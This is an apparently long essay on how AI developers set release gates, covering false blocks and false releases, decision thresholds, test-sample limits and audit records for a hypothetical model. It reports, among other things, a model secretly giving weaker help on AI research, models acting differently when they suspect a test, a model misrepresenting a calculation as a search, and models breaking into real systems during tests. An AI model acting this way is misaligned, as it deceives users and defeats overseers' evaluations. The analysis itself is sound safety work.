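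Even without a monitor, a developer has to decide how readily a model should give up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, has described a tension between staying within scope and persisting with a task. Suppose a user asks Tern 2 to publish a website and the usual tool fails. A persistent model might try a second tool, which could be what the user wants or could involve an account the user never meant it to touch. Gate tests that count every workaround as overstepping will favour a model that stops at the first error, while tests that reward only finished tasks will favour the fault for which OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests therefore need some cases where the model should continue and some where it should stop and ask.

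Users can report a wrongful restriction only if they notice it. A researcher who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may blame the idea instead of the model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the model gave deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI and did not tell the user. After developers reacted angrily, Anthropic made Fable notify the user, as it already did for requests about hacking or biology.

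### Revenue and older models

Lost revenue is harder to document. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Astra's staggered release frustrated paying subscribers and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, but we can't tell from their frustration how many of them left. If Tern 2 would earn $5 million a week more than Tern 1, a four-week delay costs up to $20 million in that period, plus later business from any customers who switch to a rival. A restricted release can recover some of the money. For example, Anthropic planned to charge its Mythos Preview partners, once their free credits ran out, two and a half times what it later charged for Fable 5.

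A delay also keeps people on the older model, which may be less safe. OpenAI tested how models use a computer for business tasks, where they might delete data or expose confidential information, and Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the replay of past coding tasks, Astra also drew fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol. At those rates, Sol would draw about 720 more serious flags than Astra over a million similar tasks.

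OpenAI may still have been right to delay, since it spent part of the time adding the safeguards. A more capable model can also do more damage when it goes wrong. Astra's advantage in the replay would disappear if each of its serious faults did a little more than twice as much harm as one of Sol's. Anthropic faced the same problem with Mythos Preview. It considered the model its best-aligned so far, but warned partners not to leave it unsupervised where mistakes would be hard to reverse. At a gate, developers should therefore compare the candidate with what people will use in the meantime, and consider the severity of failures as well as their number.

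### How could anyone measure false blocks?

The most obvious way to check whether a block was necessary is to release the model later and watch for serious harm. If harm follows, the block was probably justified. A quiet period is weaker evidence that the block was unnecessary, because a model with a 20% chance of causing a major incident in a year has an 89% chance of getting through its first six months without one. The world may also have changed during the delay, especially if defenders used the time to fix flaws that the model could have exploited. And the developer rarely releases exactly the model it blocked. Fable 5 was newer than Mythos Preview and had additional classifiers, so a safe record for Fable 5 would not show that Anthropic could have safely released Mythos Preview in April.

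When a rival releases an equally capable model, a developer can test whether its own model was safe enough without taking the risk itself. GPT-2's replicas provided such a test for about ten weeks. But models of the same size can differ in the ability that matters. Grover was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news, while an undergraduate's replica was much worse than the original. A rival's release also changes the situation being tested. Withholding a model achieves less once people can get the same help elsewhere, so a block that seems unnecessary after the rival's release may have been useful before it.

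Limited trials give the developer evidence before it decides whether to release the model to everyone. They measure benefits better than misuse, because vetted partners are unlikely to misuse the model. If a developer had room for 100 of 300 qualified defenders, it could choose them by lottery and compare how quickly the two groups fixed flaws in their systems. The difference would be a direct estimate of how much waiting for access slowed the other 200.

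Testers may hold back criticism if they think they will lose their access for it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access. A model can also leak during a limited trial. The weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company first offered it as a hosted model, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

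Blind re-evaluation comes closest to the test that Brundage wanted for GPT-2. New reviewers receive the evidence available on the day of the decision, without the model's name, the outcome or anything that happened afterwards. This removes hindsight and shows whether another group would have made the same choice. But disagreement alone doesn't identify the false blocks. Suppose a developer has blocked 15 unsafe candidates and five safe ones, and the new reviewers approve 80% of safe candidates and 20% of unsafe ones. They will approve seven of the 20, and three of those seven will be unsafe. Because both groups see the same evidence, they will also both miss anything important that the original tests missed.

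As in the student competition, the developer could add cases where it already knows the right answer. For example, it could disguise the results of a model that has been widely used for two years without serious trouble and submit them with the other cases. If reviewers regularly block models like that, the gate is too strict, at least for models of that kind. The method works less well at the frontier, where no model with the same abilities has been in use for long.

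## How should false releases be weighed against false blocks?

Making a gate stricter usually prevents some false releases and causes more false blocks. How strict it should be depends on how bad each error is and how likely the candidate is to be unsafe. Decision theory gives a way to calculate a cut-off from these.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that Tern 2 is unsafe, given everything the developer has learned from testing. Let R be the cost of a false release and B the cost of a false block, counting harm to everyone affected. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of releasing Tern 2 is pR, since the loss occurs only if the model is unsafe, and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − p)B. Release is therefore the better choice when

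p < B/(B + R)

With B = 2 and R = 100, the cut-off is 2/102, or about 2%. At a 1% risk, releasing the model has an expected loss of 1 and blocking it has an expected loss of 1.98, so the developer should release it. At a 5% risk, the expected losses are 5 and 1.9, so the developer should block it. The units don't matter, because multiplying both B and R by ten doesn't change the cut-off.

The rule also lets us infer from a developer's decisions how it weighs the two errors. A developer that releases a model it considers 10% likely to be unsafe is treating a false release as at most nine times as bad as a false block, even if nobody at the company has compared the two.

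Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill, and their intuitive thresholds often differ from the calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed attempts to find the probability of tuberculosis at which treatment becomes worthwhile. The calculated threshold was about 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. In one survey of 242 health workers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the typical answer was 25%, while the workers' own views of the harms implied 2–3%. This may be because they considered it worse to cause a death through treatment than to let the disease cause one. A release committee could be just as inconsistent, so it makes sense to ask its members for B and R before asking for a verdict.

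### When is escalation worth its cost?

Suppose the developer can also escalate to a review that always determines correctly whether the model is safe, with a fixed loss of 1 for the delay and the reviewers' time. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, release has an expected loss of 100p, which is less than 1 when p is below 1%. A block has an expected loss of 2(1 − p), which is less than 1 when p is above 50%. The developer should therefore release when p is below 1%, block when it is above 50%, and escalate in between. In general, if the losses from a review, a false release and a false block are C, R and B, the developer should escalate when p is between C/R and 1 − C/B.

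The lower limit appears in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a paper on automated systems that either act or pass a case to a person. Its best rule is to act only when the chance of error is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. The proof requires the system's confidence to be calibrated, meaning it is right 99% of the time when it is 99% confident. A developer that estimates a 1% chance of error when it should estimate 4% will release models it should have sent for review.

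Real reviewers make mistakes, and this narrows the band from both ends. If a review catches a fraction s of unsafe candidates and clears a fraction t of safe ones, the expected cost of escalation becomes

C + p(1 − s)R + (1 − p)(1 − t)B

The table uses the same costs as before and assumes that the review is equally accurate on both kinds of candidate.

| Review is right | Release below | Escalate between | Block above |
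|---|---|---|---|
| **Always** | 1.0% | 1.0% and 50% | 50% |
| **95% of the time** | 1.2% | 1.2% and 13% | 13% |
| **90% of the time** | 1.3% | 1.3% and 6.8% | 6.8% |
| **80% of the time** | 1.7% | 1.7% and 2.8% | 2.8% |
| **70% of the time** | 2.0% | never | 2.0% |

The upper limit falls so fast because a review is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose Tern 2 has a 20% chance of being unsafe and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time clears it. The chance that it is unsafe falls to 2.7%, which is still above the 2% cut-off, so the developer should block it with or without the review.

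Medicine has used this three-way choice, between withholding treatment, testing and treating, since Pauker and Kassirer set it out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives general formulas for the two limits between these options when a test costs something and can be wrong. But Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that a test's accuracy is fixed in these models, although doctors can choose the score at which many tests count as positive. Ignoring that choice leads to too little testing.

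The same applies to reviewers. If the risk is 20%, they could demand stronger evidence before clearing Tern 2, and so catch 99% of unsafe candidates but clear only 80% of safe ones. A clearance would then lower the risk to 0.3%, and the review would be worth having. With reviewers this strict, the band extends up to 23%. A developer should therefore tell its reviewers how risky it already thinks the model is.

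Cutting a review short can also cost more than it saves. At a 5% risk, a review that costs 1 and is right 95% of the time has a total expected cost of 1.35. A review that costs half as much but is right 80% of the time has a total of 1.88, barely less than the 1.90 for blocking the model outright. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a method for approving business uses of AI, accounts for this by counting review as both an expense and a control on losses. The business owner, the model owner and the risk staff also agree on two thresholds for each measure before they see the results. A system that falls between the two thresholds gets conditional approval.

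Thresholds set without weighing the consequences of each decision can imply odd priorities. Suppose a gate sends a candidate to review when the risk that it is unsafe reaches 50%, and blocks it at 80%. Assuming review makes no errors, these thresholds are the best choice only if a false release is twice as bad as having to do a review and a false block is five times as bad, which makes a false block two and a half times as bad as a false release. That weighting might suit a document-search tool, but it is hard to justify for a model that knows virology.

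### What can a clean test record establish?

To use any of these cut-offs, the developer needs a value for p, and testing provides only indirect evidence of it. If Tern 2 fails in a fraction f of uses, the chance that it passes n independent tests without failing is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when f is about 3/n, so after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). After 3,000 tests with no failures, the rate could therefore still be as high as one in 1,000 uses. If users have a million conversations a day with Tern 2, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day.

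A failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the chance of missing failures of different frequencies and compared it with the sizes of eight public test suites. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight has 2,100.

| True failure rate | Missed by 520 tests | By 2,100 | By 10,000 | By 100,000 |
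|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **1 in 1,000** | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **1 in 10,000** | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| **1 in 100,000** | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Existing test suites are good enough for common failures but almost useless for very rare ones. Kaur argues that for the rarest harms, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for ever larger benchmarks.

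Kaur also ties the number of tests needed to how bad each error is. Suppose 5% of candidates are unsafe, and that an unsafe version of Tern 2 would fail once in 1,000 uses and a safe one once in 2,000. With B = 2 and R = 100, the developer has to reduce the probability that the candidate is unsafe from 5% to 2%, which takes about 1,930 tests without a failure. If a false release were ten times as bad, it would take about 6,500. If both failure rates were ten times lower, it would take about 19,000 with the original B and R.

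A single failure can be evidence that a model is safe. If an unsafe model fails 1% of tests and a safe one fails 0.5%, the unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 tests and the safe one two or three times. Seeing only one failure in those 520 tests multiplies the odds that the model is the safe one by about seven. A rule that blocks release after any failure makes sense for intolerable failures, but for common, minor ones it discards useful information.

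For tasks with several steps, the meaning of a clean record also depends on how the model can retry. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous four-step task in which an AI agent has failed each step ten times. Those failures are still consistent with a success rate of about 9% per step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. A report of "no successes" is therefore not enough to judge the risk unless it also specifies how much progress a failed attempt erases.

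Some methods try to estimate how often rare failures occur without running millions of tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks an unlikely event into a series of more likely stages and multiplies their probabilities. If there are six stages and each occurs one time in ten, given the one before, the event has a one-in-a-million probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the worst queries to a much larger number of uses. Both methods replace some testing with assumptions about the untested part of the distribution. The 2025 forecasts, for instance, assume that future queries resemble the test queries, but attackers may adapt theirs to the model.

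### Why real tests fall short of the formula

The rule of three requires independent tests drawn from the situations the model will meet in use. Developers seldom have either.

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The 1,000 prompts then count as about 300 independent ones, and if there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 1%. In Kaur's terms, an expert who tries 100 prompts in a row, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial rather than 100.

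The test prompts may also be unlike anything users write. Kaur compared two popular suites with 9,089 real queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. They may still be good tests of an attack, since real attackers don't write like ordinary users either. But a low failure rate on one set of prompts doesn't rule out a high failure rate on another.

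Models can distinguish tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into the two groups. It labelled 98.9–100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This matters if models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other dangerous tasks. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes, so part of this gap may come from differences between the tasks that arouse suspicion and those that don't. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only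 in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the sample realistic by taking old ChatGPT conversations and having the new model write the next reply. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the simulations had predicted the direction 84% of the time. On the types that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also covered, the simulations were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. The simulated conversations were also hard to distinguish from real ones.

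The estimates of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave were less impressive, and overall no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst estimate was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate among users was 35.2. An estimate that can be 21 times too low is a poor basis for a cut-off of 2%. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live systems, which OpenAI can fix. Sample size is a harder problem, because a disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

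When a model behaves differently under test, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends limiting the safety claim to what the evidence still supports. For Tern 2, that might mean claiming a failure rate only "in tests it probably recognised", which is much less useful for a gate.

### Most blocks can be false in a good gate

Suppose 5% of candidates are unsafe, and the gate correctly judges 90% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones. It would then handle 1,000 candidates as follows.

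| | Released | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **950 safe candidates** | 855 | 95 |
| **50 unsafe candidates** | 5 | 45 |

Of the 140 blocks, 95 (68%) are false, but the gate is still useful. With B = 2 and R = 100, its errors produce a total loss of 690, compared with 5,000 for releasing every candidate and 1,900 for blocking every candidate. A blocked candidate has a 32% chance of being unsafe, far above the 2% at which blocking becomes worthwhile. If a good review adds a loss of 1 per candidate, the developer should escalate blocked candidates for review instead of treating the first result as final.

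The same arithmetic applies to monitoring after release, where the numbers are larger. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% will raise 10,000 false alarms over a million harmless actions. If the staff can read only 500 alarms, it matters which 500 they read.

### Many tests, one candidate

If a developer keeps adding tests and requires a model to pass all of them, it will eventually block almost every model. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a safe model fails at least one 64% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%, and tests that lenient would miss more real problems.

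Another solution is to let candidates fail a few tests. *The Price of Correlated Tests* works through a case with 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, as might happen when a developer picks a winner from hundreds of versions saved during training. Each test passes 30% of unacceptable candidates and fails 5% of acceptable ones, and the developer wants a model that passes the gate to have a 99% chance of being acceptable. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes is enough, and it keeps nearly all the acceptable candidates. Requiring all 20 would keep only 36% of them. A gate can allow failures in this way only on tests that are all rough measures of the same thing, not on hard blocks.

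Tests of the same thing tend to miss the same flaws. The table shows how many tests the developer would need, given this overlap, to reach 99% if the candidate had to pass them all.

| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 8 | 66% |
| **0.3** | 74 | 30% |
| **0.5** | 5,182 | 10% |

A developer is also likely to get the correlation wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a team screens 500 versions with 12 tests, assumes a correlation of 0.2 and expects 0.4 false releases. If the correlation is really 0.4, the team should expect 4.3. All these figures come from a model with invented error rates, so they can't be used to decide how many tests a particular gate needs. But they suggest that a developer with 12 similar tests would gain more by adding a different kind of test than by adding another similar one.

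### Many attempts, one standard

Resubmitting a model after each block gives an unsafe candidate more chances to pass. If it has a 10% chance of passing each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five. To keep the total chance at 10% over five tries, the developer would have to lower the chance on each try to about 2%. But developers don't usually know in advance how many tries they will need.

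*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a method that remains valid however many times someone looks at the results. The method is for deciding whether to release individual outputs of a workflow, such as a program that a coding agent keeps revising, rather than a model. The danger is similar, though, because a wrong program gets a new chance to score well at every revision.

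One method starts with a reference pool of wrong programs that scored well. Each new program's score gets a p-value, roughly the share of the pool that scored at least as high. A running product starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor for each p-value, with smaller p-values giving larger factors. The workflow releases the program when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of false release, so an α of 10% requires a product of 10. If the agent cannot solve the task and the pool is a fair benchmark, the product doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, however long the agent keeps trying.

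Cho and Sun tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model that wrote ten programs in sequence for each problem. The workflow had access to the results of 30 tests, and another 70 hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. On 30 of the problems the model never produced a correct program, so any release was false. It solved the other 148 at least once.

| Stopping rule | False releases on 30 unsolved problems | Releases on 148 solved problems | Wrong among those releases |
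|---|---|---|---|
| **Running total, α = 20%** | 3.3% | 80.4% | 0% |
| **Running total, α = 10%** | 0% | 77.0% | 0% |
| **Running total, α = 5%** | 0% | 74.3% | 0.9% |
| **One p-value below 20%** | 6.7% | 99.3% | 2.7% |
| **One p-value below 10%** | 0% | 0% | none released |
| **Model seems confident** | 76.7% | 78.4% | 12.1% |
| **Score is high and stable** | 23.3% | 93.2% | 2.9% |

The running total did much better than the two common shortcuts at the bottom. It also succeeded where a single p-value could not. Many wrong programs in the pool had perfect scores, so even a perfect score had a p-value of about 15%. One perfect score was therefore weak evidence, but six in a row were enough for release.

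The absence of false releases in 30 problems is limited evidence of safety. The 95% upper bound on the false release rate is about 9.5%, so the result is consistent with the promised 10% but can't establish a much lower rate. The method also assumes that a wrong program's next score is no more likely to be high than a random draw from the pool, whatever has happened so far. One of Cho and Sun's examples casts doubt on this assumption. A wrong program scored 97% ten times in a row, and its total climbed steadily to 5.5. At that rate it would have passed 10 on the fourteenth step, so the ten-step limit prevented a false release.

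Applying the method to whole models would be even harder, because a developer would need a pool of models that had scored well in tests but that it knew to be unsafe. With five such models, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/6. Successive versions of a model also tend to repeat the same mistakes, as that program did, so a second pass is weaker evidence than the first. A release gate should count every attempt and require more evidence as the attempts add up.

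### How strict should drug approval be?

Drug regulators have to balance the same two errors, and they have better data on the harm each one does. By convention, trials are designed so that a drug that doesn't work has at most a 2.5% chance of being approved. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what this limit should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States if the aim were to minimise the total expected harm to patients. By that measure, 2.5% is much too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the calculated limit was 23.9–27.8%, and slightly too lax for prostate cancer, where it was 1.2–1.5%.

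An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), explains where such numbers come from. It scores the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using deaths and years lived with disability, and scores the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07 on the same scale. It counts the harm to patients from wrongly rejecting a drug as the severity of the disease, and the harm from wrongly approving one as the side effects. The last column applies the basic rule to these figures.

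| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Approve if the chance that it is useless is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pancreatic cancer** | 0.71 | 27.9% | 91% |
| **Cirrhosis of the liver** | 0.49 | 16.6% | 88% |
| **Hypertensive heart disease** | 0.27 | 8.1% | 79% |
| **Prostate cancer** | 0.05 | 1.2% | 42% |

Approving a drug that is 90% likely to be useless can make sense for pancreatic cancer, because most patients will soon die of the disease and the chance that the drug works can be worth the side effects. The best trial for pancreatic cancer was also less than half the size of the one for prostate cancer, because a larger trial takes longer and delays the drug for everyone who needs it.

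The calculation is heavily simplified. It assumes that a drug either works by a fixed amount or does nothing except cause side effects, and that the two are equally likely before the trial. It also uses the same figure for side effects for all diseases, so a drug with unusually dangerous side effects should face a stricter test than the table implies.

The best lesson for AI is that one level of strictness won't suit every use. Holding back a model that finds security flaws may be harmful if attackers are already using something similar, whereas holding back a slightly better writing assistant does little harm. A developer can apply different cut-offs to the same model by releasing some functions and restricting others. The figures for drugs don't carry over to AI, because a drug's main risk falls on the patients who take it, usually after a doctor has explained it to them, while an AI model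 can harm people who have never used it. There is also no national survey of the damage done by false releases of AI models.

### When the harm can't be undone

Minimising expected loss works well for someone who makes many decisions and can absorb the losses. An insurer, for example, can lose money on one policy and make it up on others. This reasoning doesn't apply if a false release could kill a large part of the population, because no later decision could make up for that loss.

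Suppose a developer releases 20 models, each with a 2% chance of being unsafe, which is the most the basic rule allows. The chance that at least one of them is unsafe is 33%. To keep the total risk at 2%, the developer would need to reduce each model's risk to about 0.1%. A one-in-three chance of releasing an unsafe model may be acceptable if the harm can be repaired. For an irreversible catastrophe, a limit on the total risk makes more sense than a separate calculation for each model.

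R also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. If a false release does 100 units of harm when the developer hosts the model and 1,000 when anyone can download the weights, the cut-off falls from 2% to 0.2%. For a catastrophe that did a million units of harm, the cut-off would be two in a million. No feasible set of tests could show that a model was that safe, so the developer would need strong reasons to think that its safeguards made the catastrophe impossible, or so unlikely that tests of the model alone were irrelevant.

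A developer can usually release a blocked model later, but it can't take back weights it has published. This is a reason to wait when new information is likely to arrive soon, even if release looks slightly better today. Blocking a model can also do irreversible harm, however, for instance to patients who die before the model helps to find a treatment.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody has a good estimate of how many frontier models are unsafe. *The Price of Correlated Tests* describes how to certify a gate from data instead of assumptions. In its example, certifying a gate that keeps at least 30% of good candidates would require testing it on about 221,000 candidates known to be unacceptable and having it block all of them. By comparison, frontier developers have released a few dozen models each.

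The developer can start by asking how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the decision. Suppose it estimates that Tern 2 has a 5% chance of being unsafe. With B = 2, release is better only if R is below 38. The committee doesn't have to agree on whether R is 100 or 1,000, because it should block the release either way. Members need to debate the exact value only if some of them think it is close to 38.

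If the probability is in doubt, the developer can choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, judges medical decision rules by their maximum regret, which is the largest gap between a rule's result and the best result available. Suppose experts put the chance that Tern 2 is unsafe between 0.5% and 10%, and a perfect review carries a loss of 1. If the developer releases the model and the true figure is 10%, the expected loss is 10, which is 9 more than with a review, so the regret is 9. If it blocks the model and the figure is 0.5%, the regret is about 1.5. Escalating to a review has the smallest maximum regret, at 0.5.

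This method doesn't require a single best guess, but its result is sensitive to the range the experts give. If they say "anywhere from 0% to 100%" and no review is available, the loss could be 100 more than necessary from a release but only 2 more from a block, so the developer would block every model. Someone who wanted to stop a release could do so by claiming to know nothing.

A guess is easier to check when the person making it has to explain its basis. According to *considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026), the American drug regulator's draft guidance describes a prior probability as information from before the study, rather than a subjective belief. For Tern 2, that information could include how often earlier models in the family had serious faults that emerged only after release. The estimate would still be rough because there are few earlier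 models, but a critic could dispute the cases behind it rather than someone's intuition.

### When other people bear the cost

So far B and R have included harm to everyone. A developer that counts only its own losses will set a higher cut-off. Suppose it bears all of B, as lost sales, but only a tenth of R, because most victims of a false release would be strangers who could never recover their losses from it. Its cut-off is then 2/12, or about 17%. Even if it is honest and calculates correctly, it will want to release every model with a risk between 2% and 17%, although each of these releases does more expected harm than good.

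Counting everyone's losses fixes that problem, but the total can be the same whether millions of users suffer a small inconvenience or a few people who never agreed to the risk die. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge the same difficulty with drugs, where a small benefit to many patients may come with devastating harm to a few. They also point out that people weigh the errors differently. A patient dying of pancreatic cancer may care less about side effects than a drug company that fears lawsuits. With AI the positions are often reversed, since the company has the most to gain from the release and outsiders may have the most to lose.

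One answer is to set a limit on the risk to outsiders before comparing the harms of false releases and false blocks. For example, a developer might refuse to release a model with more than a one-in-1,000 chance of enabling a deadly attack, however useful the model is. This limit would block some releases that would have done more good than harm, and choosing it requires a judgement about how much each person's losses count. People who would bear the risk have a stronger claim to make that judgement than people who would profit from the release.

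## What records make a release decision accountable?

People who bear the risk of a release can judge the decision only if someone wrote down what the company knew and why it went ahead. A good audit record lets a stranger reconstruct the decision years later without interviewing anyone who took part.

### A record for Tern 2

Suppose Tern 2's developer released the model on 20 March and kept this record.

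| Field | Entry | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate** | Tern 2, weights file 7f3a, biology classifier 4.2, standing instructions of 14 March | Did the company ship what it had tested? |
| **Tests and results** | 1,000 biology attacks: 960 safe responses, 10 unsafe, 30 without a grade. Two earlier candidates failed, at 91% and 93% | How close was it, and how many tries did it take? |
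| **Threshold** | At least 95% safe, set on 12 January | Did anyone move the threshold after seeing the score? |
| **Missing evidence** | No attacks in Morse code or other encodings | Did the company know about the gap? |
| **Exception** | Release may go ahead without the encoded attacks if staff run them by 1 May | Which rule did the company set aside, and for how long? |
| **Dissent** | Head of biology testing wanted to wait two weeks for the encoded attacks | Did anyone object, and why? |
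| **Approver** | Chief executive, 19 March | Who answers for the decision? |
| **Reasons** | Few users will try encodings, and only vetted accounts get biology answers | Was the argument sound, given what people knew? |
| **Conditions** | Switch off biology answers if anyone publishes a working bypass | What should have reopened the decision? |

In June, someone uses a stolen account to get help with a weapon from Tern 2 by writing in Morse code, and an investigator opens the release file. The weights and classifier in use match those in the file, so the company released the system it had tested. Staff knew in March that they had not tried encoded attacks, and one of them had objected. The chief executive's reasons for releasing it anyway may still have been good enough at the time. But the company gave itself until 1 May to run the missing test, and the file contains no result. The clearest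 failure is that nobody followed up in May. If the file had contained only a score and a signature, the investigator might have concluded that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

The details behind the score also belong in the file. Tern 2 would have passed with 96% even if all 30 ungraded responses were unsafe. But if the company had lowered the threshold from 97% to 95% on 18 March, that minimum score of 96% would not show that Tern 2 had met the company's original standard. The failed candidates belong in the file too, because a pass on the third try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

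Dissent is probably the easiest field to leave out. OpenAI's first post-mortem on the GPT-4o update left out its testers' doubts.

Outsiders ask for these details after something goes wrong. After Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents, about one in 47,000. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which models, dates and types of test those runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. It also asked for the prompts and the models' reasoning, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. The rate is hard to interpret without those answers. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

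A developer can also let others check that nobody has rewritten the file since release day by publishing its hash that day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single letter of the file produces a different code. An auditor who receives the file later can compute the code again and compare. The published hash doesn't reveal the file's contents to the public. A match shows that the entries haven't changed since release day, but not that they were true when staff wrote them.

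### What outsiders can read

Most of a record like Tern 2's would normally stay inside the company, so outsiders have to piece together what they can from documents written for other purposes.

| Record | Who can read it | When it appears | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal logs and decision files** | Staff, and authorities that can demand them | As the work happens | The public can't see them |
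| **System card** | Everyone | With the model | Little about objections or rejected candidates |
| **Periodic risk report** | Everyone, apart from redactions | Every three to six months at Anthropic | Doesn't accompany each release |
| **Outside review** | Everyone, apart from confidential details | Often weeks or months later | Readers may not see the evidence behind the verdict |

Internal logs are the most detailed of these records. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles. Such logs would show that someone started a training run or changed a classifier, but not why, so the company still needs to write down its reasons. Anthropic also warns that future models may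 do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it, so the company needs to record which evidence came from AI systems.

### Corrections to Astra's system card

A system card is the public record closest to the release, but the company can edit it afterwards. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and logged changes to it on 9, 22 and 29 September. For the first 19 days, the card contained wrong scores for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because OpenAI had run the test with the wrong configuration. It corrected the scores on 22 September.

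OpenAI deserves credit for dating the correction and giving the cause. But the log omits the old scores, which someone judging the decision to release Astra would need because they were the figures available at launch. The log also omits the chart comparing how often models reasoned about their own grading, which OpenAI removed on 9 September, saying it caused confusion. OpenAI handled its revised alignment tests better. It added a note to the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so readers could see that the tests had changed.

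The card's comparisons raise a similar problem. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so if Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol on a test, a reader may not know which version of Sol it beat. Keeping every edition of the card online, with the exact model version beside each score, would solve both problems at almost no expense.

### Anthropic's risk reports

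Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and says it won't publish one with each new model. The report covers the models in use on a set date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, so it did not include Claude Mythos 5.1, which was released in September. If Anthropic published the next report a full six months later, a model released on 16 July might not appear in a report until mid-February.

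Anthropic must publish an analysis early when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant.

Each of Anthropic's risk reports must describe the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about its abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards and how well they work. Anthropic must also estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists a chain of numbered claims about misalignment, a section on the argument's limitations, and a review of the assessment by Claude. Numbered claims help critics dispute one step without rejecting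 the whole report.

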